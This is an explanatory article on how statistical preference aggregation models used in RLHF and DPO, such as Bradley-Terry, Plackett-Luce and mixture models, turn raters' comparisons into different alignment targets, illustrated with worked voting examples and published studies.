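# How the choice of preference aggregation model changes an AI alignment target

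## From individual choices to an alignment target

A preference aggregation model is a statistical model or rule that turns many people's choices into one collective preference. Developers use these models in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. They ask people, called raters, to compare or rank a system's responses, fit an aggregation model to the answers, and train the system towards the responses the model ranks highest. The collective preference that guides this training is the system's alignment target. Statisticians, psychologists and economists developed the standard aggregation models long before chatbots existed. Two of these models can rank different responses first when fitted to the same choices.

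### How comparisons train a system

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Their contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The developers used these rankings to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score. Finally, the system answered about 31,000 unlabeled prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which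 was more than a hundred times larger.

The trained system is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. Training favours a high average reward and penalises drift from the distribution the policy started with. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between the two:

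new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(β × r(y))

Here r(y) is the reward of response y, and β is the tilt strength, which sets how far training moves the policy towards high-reward responses. (Zeng and colleagues write β for the reciprocal, as many papers do.) If response A scores one point more than response B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 5.

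Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons in one step. DPO still relies on an aggregation model. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives DPO from the same Bradley-Terry model that most reward models use.

### Why the fit is also a collective decision

Suppose 100 raters each compare two responses once, and 58 choose B over A. All 100 might lean slightly towards B, so that each would choose it about 58% of the time if asked repeatedly. Alternatively, 58 might firmly prefer B while 42 just as firmly prefer A. One comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases, and the reward model is the same in both. In the first case, the model estimates a preference that every rater shares, and more data would make that estimate more precise. In the second, more data would only give a more precise estimate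 of the size of each group, and training the system towards B settles a disagreement in favour of the larger group.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) study the problem using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. They argue that when raters inherently disagree, fitting a reward "becomes a form of preference aggregation". Even under the usual assumption that conflicting labels are noise around a shared truth, the fitted scores implement a voting rule. For the Bradley-Terry model, that rule is close to the Borda count.

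Raters disagree about AI responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. In a census-matched sample of US participants, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, found that even the most popular of 21 language models had only a 45% chance of coming first when it appeared beside up to three others. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT follows the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and they did not claim that it follows a broader notion of human values.

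On many tasks, the choice of aggregation model matters little. Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard methods have worked well where raters largely agree, and any sensible model will rank a response first if nearly everyone prefers it. The choice starts to matter on prompts where people want different things.

### Random utility

Most of the standard models start from random utility. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in the 1920s, and the economist Daniel McFadden, as *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) recounts, formalised it in 1974 as a way to estimate preferences from choices. A person who faces several options attaches a utility to each and picks the option with the highest. The utility of option A is a score plus noise:

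U(A) = r(A) + ε(A)

Each option A has a fixed score r(A) and a noise term ε(A) that varies. A person chooses A over B when r(A) + ε(A) exceeds r(B) + ε(B), that is, when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than the score gap r(A) − r(B). The probability of choosing A therefore depends on the score gap and the distribution of the noise. The link function is the curve that converts the score gap into this probability.

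If the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution. The link function is then σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one 73%, and a gap of two 88%. Models with this kind of noise form the logit family. Normally distributed noise gives the probit curve instead. The raters' answers don't require a developer to use the logistic curve, which became standard largely because it makes the formulas short.

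The noise can represent variation within one person, who might answer differently tomorrow, or differences between people. The logit formulas are the same either way. But if the noise represents differences between people, independence is a strong assumption. It implies that a rater's unusual fondness for A carries no information about how that rater feels about B or C, which is seldom true of tastes in politics or religion.

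### The choice formulas

The **Bradley-Terry model** is the logit model for choices between two options:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and says Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Zermelo used "playing strengths", which are the exponentials of the scores. An option's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of their two strengths. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every option changes none of them. Analysts therefore fix the scores by convention, such as making them sum to zero.

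A developer fits the model by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Each comparison contributes a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(score of winner − score of loser))). The penalty is about 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes the prompt and response as input, so it can also score responses that no rater saw.

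The **first-choice model** extends the formula to a larger menu and uses only each rater's top option. For three options:

P(A from A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

Dividing this by the matching expression for B cancels C and leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)). The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025), the logit is the only random utility model with this property. The paper repeats a classic objection to IIA. Suppose riders split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus, and a second company adds a red bus that they like exactly as much as the first. Under IIA, each of the three buses gets a third of the riders, so the red buses' combined share rises from a half to two-thirds.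 We would expect the two red buses to share the original half instead.

The **Plackett-Luce model** covers rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a rater picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))) × exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)))

The blog column *Survey Statistics* (2026) illustrates this with a voter who ranks the candidates Other, Left, Right. That ranking gives two observations, a choice of Other from all three candidates and a choice of Left from the remaining two. According to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, economists and marketing researchers arrived at the model independently, so it is also called rank-ordered logit and exploded logit.

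With only two options, the product has a single factor, the Bradley-Terry formula. If raters follow Plackett-Luce, the two models also agree on any pair within a longer ranking. Suppose A, B and C have strengths a, b and c. A ranks above B either by coming first, with probability a/(a+b+c), or by coming second behind C, with probability c/(a+b+c) × a/(a+b). These add up to a/(a+b), the Bradley-Terry probability that A is preferred to B.

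Real raters may not follow the model, in which case Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry can produce different scores. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of A, B, C as two choices: A from all three, then B over C. A developer who splits the ranking into pairs and fits Bradley-Terry counts three: A over B, A over C and B over C. When all scores are equal, Plackett-Luce gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. Bradley-Terry gives each one 1/8, the product of three pairwise probabilities, because it treats the pairs as independent. The six rankings then total only 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 goes to cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Because the two methods weigh the same rankings differently, they can produce different compromises when no single set of scores fits every rater.

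A **mixture model** drops the single set of scores. The population consists of types of rater, each with its own scores, and the probability of a choice is the average over types:

P(A over B) = w₁ × σ(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂ × σ(r₂(A) − r₂(B)) + …

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the types' shares of the population and sum to one. The two firm camps of 58 and 42 raters are a mixture with weights 0.58 and 0.42 and score gaps so wide that each camp's choice is nearly certain. The same averaging works for first choices and whole rankings, and a continuous distribution of tastes can replace the separate types. A mixture of logits generally violates IIA, even though each type satisfies it.

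### Which data allow which model

The format in which annotators answer limits which models a developer can fit. The simplest record contains two responses and a mark on the preferred one, without identifying the annotator. HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, uses this format. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt and no identifiers to link choices made by the same person.

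Such data are enough to fit the Bradley-Terry model, or a pairwise model with a different link function, but they reveal very little about which tastes go together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this for a probit model with correlated noise terms. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations yield the same pairwise probabilities. For example, if all options have the same average utility, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. They also prove that the correlations can be identified if people choose the best of three options instead of the better of two.

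With several comparisons from each identified rater, a developer can see whether the people who chose B over A also tend to choose C over D. The developer may be able to use these patterns to identify types of rater and fit a mixture model.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset offers more responses per choice and links each choice to a known rater. Its 3,603 annotators, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, repeatedly picked a favourite out of four responses. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons, with a median of 67 per annotator. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreement over a single prompt directly visible. The researchers also instructed a language model to write candidate responses that represent diverse values, because independently sampled responses tend to be similar and leave raters little to disagree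 about.

A rater's choice of one favourite out of four responses is the input a first-choice model needs. The choice does not rank the other three responses, so it cannot support the later stages of Plackett-Luce. Developers often turn it into pairs instead. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained Bradley-Terry reward models on an English subset with 45,800 conversation turns and about 137,000 pairs. Each turn gives three pairs, one for each response the favourite beat, so one rater's decision enters the fit three times.

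PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, contains ratings from 1,500 people who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In the opening turn, each participant saw up to four responses and placed each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which it hid so that earlier ratings would not anchor later ones. In later turns, participants rated two responses at a time, both from the model they had liked best in the opening turn. Ratings can be converted into rankings, and rankings into pairs or first choices, but not the other way around. The opening turns can therefore be used with any of the models above, although ties complicate this.

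Ratings also record how strongly someone prefers a response, which rankings do not. Kirk and colleagues caution that ratings are hard to compare between people, since a participant who gives an 80 may be no more enthusiastic than one who gives a 60. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM has one rater per prompt. To find disagreement, the researchers had to search for people who happened to ask the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists.

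Full rankings give the developer the most freedom, since one can fit Plackett-Luce to the whole order, keep only the top option, or split each ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's developers split theirs into pairs. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield six. Tang and Feng warn that this reduction may distort the preferences behind the ranking. Many real rankings are incomplete. The manual for Stata's *cmrologit*, a command that fits Plackett-Luce, uses a study in which 22 human resource managers picked and ranked the best six of 20 fictitious job applicants. The model still applies, because the product of choice probabilities ends after the sixth choice. If a dataset records only the favourite, the command fits the same model as ordinary first-choice software. The manual also states an assumption that reward modelling usually leaves unstated, that all respondents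 value the attributes of the options in the same way.

### The 100-rater example

A small dataset makes the stakes concrete. In the 100-rater example, 100 people rank three responses to the same prompt, and only three of the six possible rankings occur:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | A | B | C |
| 33 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

A has 42 first choices, C has 33 and B has 25. In head-to-head votes, B and C each beat A by 58 to 42, and B beats C by 67 to 33. B is therefore the majority winner, the option that beats every other head to head.

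These counts violate IIA. Raters choose B over C by two to one when those are the only options, but more choose C than B when A is also available. A logit model would have to score B above C to match the head-to-head vote and C above B to match the first choices, so no single set of scores can fit both.

The format of the data would matter here too. Imagine a different population of 100 raters, in which 58 rank B, C, A, 33 rank A, C, B, and 9 rank A, B, C. All three head-to-head results are the same as above, but B now has 58 first choices and C has none. A developer who held only anonymous pairs could not tell the two populations apart. A developer who also knew the number of first choices could, using arithmetic from a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. Everyone who prefers B to C either ranks B first or ranks A, B, C. Subtracting B's first choices from its 67 votes against C therefore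 gives the number who rank A, B, C, which is 67 − 25 = 42 in the earlier example and 67 − 58 = 9 in this one.

Even with complete rankings from these 100 raters, a developer still has to pick a target by deciding which of the three options the AI should prefer. A is the favourite of the largest group but the last choice of 58 raters. B wins both of its head-to-head votes and is nobody's last choice, but only a quarter of the raters rank it first. C has more first choices than B but loses to B head-to-head by a wide margin.

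## Fitting one Bradley-Terry model and reading what it computes

Developers with rankings like those in the 100-rater example often split them into pairs, pool the pairs from all raters and fit one Bradley-Terry model. Under idealised conditions, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against randomly drawn alternatives. This happens whether or not the developer intends it, because of how the fit balances wins against losses.

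### From wins and losses to the Borda score

Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(score of loser − score of winner)), and fitting the model means finding the scores that minimize the total penalty. At that minimum, a small change in the score r(y) of any one response y does not change the total to first order. This is called the first-order condition.

If y won its comparison with z, the penalty changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 1. If y lost, the penalty changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − 0. In both cases, the first term is the model's predicted probability that y wins, and the number after the minus sign is what happened, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Adding up all of y's comparisons gives:

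rate of change of the total penalty = wins the model predicts for y − wins y actually has

The best-fitting scores make this difference zero for every response, so each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. (The exact match is special to the logistic curve. Other link functions give some comparisons more weight than others.)

Dividing by the number of comparisons turns wins into shares. If every response meets the same mix of opponents, then:

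Borda(y) = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The opponents are the same for every response, so the right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases whenever r(y) does. A response with a higher Borda score than another must therefore also have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry were among those who rediscovered it. The early authors assumed that the choice probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model, but the argument about the ranking holds for any probabilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the result for RLHF.

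In the 100-rater example, each pair of responses receives 100 votes, so each response takes part in 200 comparisons:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Wins out of 200 | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 42 | 42 | 84 | 42% | −0.22 |
| B | 58 | – | 67 | 125 | 62.5% | +0.34 |
| C | 58 | 33 | – | 91 | 45.5% | −0.12 |

If all three rewards start at zero, the model predicts 100 wins for each response. That is too few for B and too many for A and C, so the fit raises B and lowers the others until the totals match. (A never meets itself, so the three responses do not have quite the same opponents. Adding an imaginary tie between each response and itself removes the difference without affecting the fit.)

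With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 36% of the time (the actual figure is 42%), A beats C 48% of the time (actually 42%) and B beats C 61% of the time (actually 67%). Each prediction is off by nearly six percentage points, but the errors cancel in each response's total, so the totals match. No single set of scores can fit all three pairs, because B and C beat A by the same margin, which would require them to have equal scores, yet B beats C by two to one.

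### When the Borda reading holds

The derivation requires every response to face the same mix of opponents. Halpern and colleagues ensure this by assuming that both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from one distribution. If a developer instead compares one response mostly with weak opponents and another mostly with strong ones, the first can win a larger share of its comparisons and still receive a lower reward, because the fit adjusts for the strength of the opponents, as a chess rating does.

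The result also assumes unlimited data. If a developer drew 100 new raters for each pair from a large population with the same proportions as the 100-rater example, chance would put A ahead of C more than a quarter of the time, but B's rank would almost never change. In real datasets, a response often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model must estimate its score from similar responses.

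If every rater prefers one response to all the others, no finite reward fits best, because raising that response's reward always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the square of each reward, with a strength λ that the developer sets. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that a response's actual win share then equals its predicted share plus a term proportional to its own reward. This sum still rises with the reward, so ranking responses by reward still gives the Borda ranking.

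Real systems are least likely to meet the condition that each response's score can be set independently. A neural network computes all its scores from shared parameters, so it cannot always raise one without changing others. As an extreme example, suppose A is the shortest of the three responses, C the longest and B exactly halfway between, and the reward model can only multiply length by a constant. Rewards must then rise or fall steadily with length, so B cannot come first. The best fit to the 100 raters' votes is a small positive constant, which ranks C first, B second and A last.

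Halpern and colleagues report a more troubling result for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. For a broad class of penalties, including the Bradley-Terry one, they show that in some populations every rater prefers one response to another, yet the fitted reward ranks the two in the opposite order. This can happen because the same weights are fitted to all the comparisons, and a unanimous pair may have little influence on them. Halpern and colleagues construct such populations but don't estimate how common they are. The simplest version of their proof also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the weights.

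### Why broad acceptability beats intense support

In the 100-rater example, B comes first although it has the fewest first choices. The reason is easiest to see with the traditional Borda count, which gives a response one point for each alternative that a rater ranks below it. With three responses, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. B gets 50 points from the 25 raters who rank it first and 75 from the 75 who rank it second, for a total of 125. A gets 84 points from the 42 raters who rank it first and none from the others.

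A response's Borda score counts how many alternatives it beats, regardless of the margin. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this score is an average of percentiles, to which each rater contributes the response's position among all the candidates in that rater's own ordering. A rater who loves the top response and a rater who finds it only marginally better than the rest both contribute the maximum.

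*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates the effect with three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short one at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of about 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. But if raters in each group choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others in about 50.3% of comparisons, so it gets the highest Borda score. The utilities of 4 affect this score much less than they affect the average, because each comparison counts as one vote however strong the rater's preference is.

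One reason to want this compression is that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Halpern and colleagues offer another when they describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly opposes, though they also repeat the classic complaint that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones.

The Borda winner can lose to a response that most raters rank first. If 60 raters rank the responses to another prompt D, E, F and 40 rank them E, F, D, then D beats both rivals by 60 to 40 and wins 120 of its 200 comparisons. E wins 140, 40 against D and all 100 against F, so a pooled Bradley-Terry fit gives E the highest reward.

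D's supporters could prevent this by lying. If 21 of them falsely ranked F above E, E's total would fall to 119 and D would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known for giving voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, and that RLHF inherits this incentive. Raters could exploit it reliably only if they had some idea of how others vote.

### Changing the result without changing the raters

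A response's Borda score depends on which responses it is compared with, as well as on the raters. In the 100-rater example, B comes first however often the developer samples each response, but the order of A and C depends on the sampling. C beats A head to head, but A does better than C against B, so A overtakes C once B makes up more than about 47% of the sampled responses.

In other cases, changing how often each response is sampled can change which one has the highest Borda score. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of raters. The first group gives three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time. Against the third response, the first wins 57% of the time and the second wins 52%. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled candidates and the other two split the rest equally,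 the second response has the highest Borda score. When the third makes up 4%, the first response has the highest score, although the average utilities are still 4.5, 5 and 4. Even unlimited data would not prevent this, because the Borda scores themselves depend on how often each response is sampled.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four possible answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers treated the answers as candidate responses and estimated their utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When all four answers were equally likely to be sampled as opponents, the third had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility.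 Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question as an illustration, but they report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

In RLHF, each response is usually compared with others that a language model generated, so the Borda scores depend on what that model tends to generate. Collecting more varied candidates, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment, also changes which responses each one is compared with.

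#### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose a developer adds a paraphrase of B to the 100-rater example, and the raters treat it exactly like B and split evenly between the two versions. Each response is now in 300 comparisons. A wins 42 votes against each of its three opponents, for a total of 126. C wins 58 against A and 33 against each version of B, for a total of 124. A moves ahead of C even though the paraphrase adds no information about what the raters want.

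Social choice theorists call such duplicates clones. Procaccia and colleagues define a reward-learning method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes any reward, and the two responses receive nearly the same reward. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit lacks this property.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. The method assigns every possible response to the nearest sampled one, and a sampled response's weight is the fraction of the space assigned to it. In the fit, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. For example, suppose the possible responses fill a square and the developer has sampled three of its corners. The middle corner of the three has a weight of 0.25, and the two outer corners have 0.375 each. If the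 developer adds a response very close to one outer corner, that corner and its near-duplicate have a combined weight of 0.42, while the other outer corner drops only to 0.34 and the middle corner to 0.24. In the 100-rater example, if A, B and C start with equal weights, B and its paraphrase share B's original third, and C returns to second place.

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on one prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers built one dataset without added near-duplicates and one with them. The standard reward model scored descriptions about romance highest on the first dataset and descriptions about art highest on the second. The weighted reward model gave each topic roughly the same average reward on both. The experiment shows that near-duplicates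 can reverse a learned preference. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the raters were simulated and the researchers added the near-duplicates deliberately.

Halpern and colleagues note that the weighted fit's guarantee holds only relative to the developer's chosen measure of distance between responses. The proof also assumes that raters choose almost at random between near-identical responses. Suppose that in the example with D, E and F, F is E with a spelling mistake, and every rater notices the mistake and prefers E. Without F, D beats E by 60 to 40 and has the higher reward. Adding F puts E first, as calculated above. Giving D a weight of one half and E and F a quarter each only narrows E's lead, to a weighted win share of 57.5% against 55% for D.

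#### Majority labels

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this, treating minority votes as noise. A pair that split 58 to 42 then counts the same in the fit as a unanimous one. A response's win share becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, another classic voting method.

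For D, E and F, the change puts D first instead of E, because D wins both of its majority contests and E wins one. In the 100-rater example the order remains B, C, A, but the fit no longer reflects how close the votes were. B now wins every comparison, and without the penalty on large scores its reward would grow without limit. The change makes no difference to a dataset such as HH, where each comparison has only one label, because that label is already the majority.

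### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues found the Borda result while studying hidden context, their term for anything that influences a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, the day of the week and passing errors of judgement.

They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company trains the reward model on users' votes without data on their incomes, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of users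 vote against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled fit still ranks responses by average utility if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. The Pell Grant case violates this assumption because income affects how people value information about the grant far more than it affects how they value other advice.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single score. One version describes the distribution with a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced values. Training raises the probability that a utility drawn from the preferred response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's. A wide distribution suggests that raters disagree about the response. For a whole dataset, they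 compute r², the fraction of the variation in utility that comes from differences between responses, with the rest coming from hidden context. Because the method draws the two utilities independently, it can show that a response is divisive but not which other responses the same raters like.

They tested the method on HH. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in about half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model was trained without labels showing which criterion applied. The researchers then took jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each. The jailbreak rate is the percentage of these pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, it gives the higher score to the answer that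 raters judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

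The risk-averse versions score each response at the level it has only a 1% chance of falling below. A very helpful but harmful answer then scores badly, because its range of possible scores reflects the harmlessness raters' low opinion of it. Without risk aversion, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The improvement therefore came from a scoring rule that gives the strongest objections the most weight. The researchers measured how reward models scored existing answers and expected a chatbot trained on those scores to behave accordingly.

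The method detected the mixture of instructions. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 for the two combined. In the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different values for the same data, the drop in r² for the combined data is more informative than any single value.

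Shirali and colleagues later showed that the Borda result also applies to DPO. If DPO raises the probability of one response by a larger factor than that of another, the first response has the higher Borda score. By 2026, An and Du's review of machine learning methods for collective decisions, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treated the link between preference learning and the Borda count as established.

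### A parallel dispute over conjoint surveys

Political scientists have argued about the same kind of average. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher shows people pairs of hypothetical candidates with randomly assigned attributes, such as party and gender, and asks which one they would vote for. The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, which measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's chance of being chosen, averaged over voters, opponents and the candidate's other attributes.

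Researchers often read this number as the preference of a majority. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that this is a mistake, because the number can favor the opposite of what the majority prefers even when every voter is perfectly consistent. One of the paper's examples, reproduced in *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020), has five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters care mainly about party but prefer the man when two candidates share a party. The other two care mainly about gender and prefer women.

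A candidate's Borda points count the opponents that each voter ranks below that candidate. Each of the first three voters ranks the man and then the woman of the preferred party, followed by the man and then the woman of the other party. This gives the men 3 + 1 points and the women 2 + 0. Each of the other two voters ranks both women above both men, which gives the women 3 + 2 points and the men 1 + 0. Over all five voters, the women have 16 points and the men 14. Each gender has two candidates, and each candidate faces three opponents before five voters, so each gender has 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 comparisons. Women win 16 of their 30 and men win 14. Being a man therefore has an average effect of −2/30, or −1/15, although three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party.

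Bansak and colleagues defend the average because it measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected share of the vote. In this example, women win about 53% of the votes and men about 47%, averaged over all possible opponents. A party that wants to know how gender will affect its vote share needs this average, which should give more weight to the two voters who care strongly about gender because gender decides their votes. A researcher who wants to know which of two otherwise identical candidates most voters would choose needs a different number.

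Imai's slides treat both interpretations as correct, and the disagreement is over which question the average should answer. Abramson and colleagues describe conditions under which the average's sign agrees with the majority's preference, and give a method for bounding the proportion of people who prefer an attribute. Researchers still find the average difficult to interpret. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) call its interpretation "subtle" and cite both camps. The average also depends on which profiles the researcher pairs, a problem that de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai examine. A Borda score similarly depends on which responses the developer samples as opponents.

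## Using first choices, top ranks or whole rankings

An analyst with full rankings can keep only each rater's favourite, keep the top few places, fit the Plackett-Luce model to the whole list, or split every ranking into pairs for a Bradley-Terry fit. If rankings followed a Plackett-Luce model, all these approaches would give the same scores with enough data, and the analyst could pick the one that needs the least computation. When raters want different things, the approaches can produce opposite alignment targets.

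### Opposite orders from the same rankings

In the 100-rater example, 42 raters rank A > B > C, 33 rank C > B > A, and 25 rank B > C > A. The first-choice model's best-fitting strengths (the exponentials of the scores) are the shares of first choices, which are 0.42 for A, 0.33 for C and 0.25 for B. The model therefore ranks A first and B last.

The Plackett-Luce model also uses the second choices. If a, b and c are the strengths, the probability of the whole dataset is:

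[a/(a+b+c) × b/(b+c)]⁴² × [c/(a+b+c) × b/(a+b)]³³ × [b/(a+b+c) × c/(a+c)]²⁵

Each bracket is the probability of one ranking. No formula gives the best strengths directly, but a simple iteration finds them:

new strength of A = choices A won ÷ sum of (1 / total strength on offer), over all choices in which A was available

Suppose the iteration starts with strengths of one third each. A won 42 choices, all in the first round. It was available in 100 first-round choices, where the available strengths summed to 1, and in 58 second-round choices, where they summed to 2/3. Dividing by 2/3 is the same as multiplying by 1.5, so A's new strength is 42 / (100 + 58 × 1.5) = 0.225. B won 25 choices in the first round and 75 in the second, so its new strength is 100 / (100 + 75 × 1.5) = 0.471. C won 58 and gets 58 / (100 + 67 × 1.5) = 0.289. Rescaled to sum to one, the strengths are 0.228, 0.478 and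 0.294. This first step already puts B first and A last, and after a few more the strengths settle at 0.214 for A, 0.501 for B and 0.285 for C. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* notes that the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the starting point doesn't affect the result.

The table gives the scores from each fit, shifted to sum to zero, with the Bradley-Terry rewards from the previous section for comparison.

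| Data used | Model | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites | First-choice | +0.25 | −0.27 | +0.01 | A, C, B |
| Whole rankings | Plackett-Luce | −0.38 | +0.47 | −0.09 | B, C, A |
| All pairs | Bradley-Terry | −0.22 | +0.34 | −0.12 | B, C, A |

Adding the second choices reverses the order completely, but neither ranking model describes these raters well. The fitted Plackett-Luce model predicts that about 21 raters in 100 would rank B, A, C, which nobody did, and that only 14 would rank A, B, C, which 42 did. Its scores are a compromise between groups who disagree, and the formula determines what that compromise is.

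The order a Bradley-Terry model produces depends on which comparisons it is fitted to, so it can differ from the one in the table. Suppose the raters report only their favourites, and the developer turns each favourite into two pairs, one against each response it beat. A and B then meet in 67 pairs, and A wins 42 of them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives exactly this win rate for strengths of 0.42 and 0.25, and the other two pairings match in the same way, so the fit returns the first-choice scores, with A on top. The Borda result from the previous section does not apply, because the data contain no comparisons between the two responses a rater passed over. The same happens whenever all raters choose from one menu and the model can give each response a separate score. Splitting the favourites in the Community Alignment dataset into pairs lets standard software process them, but the order still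 depends on first choices alone.

### Why last place costs so much

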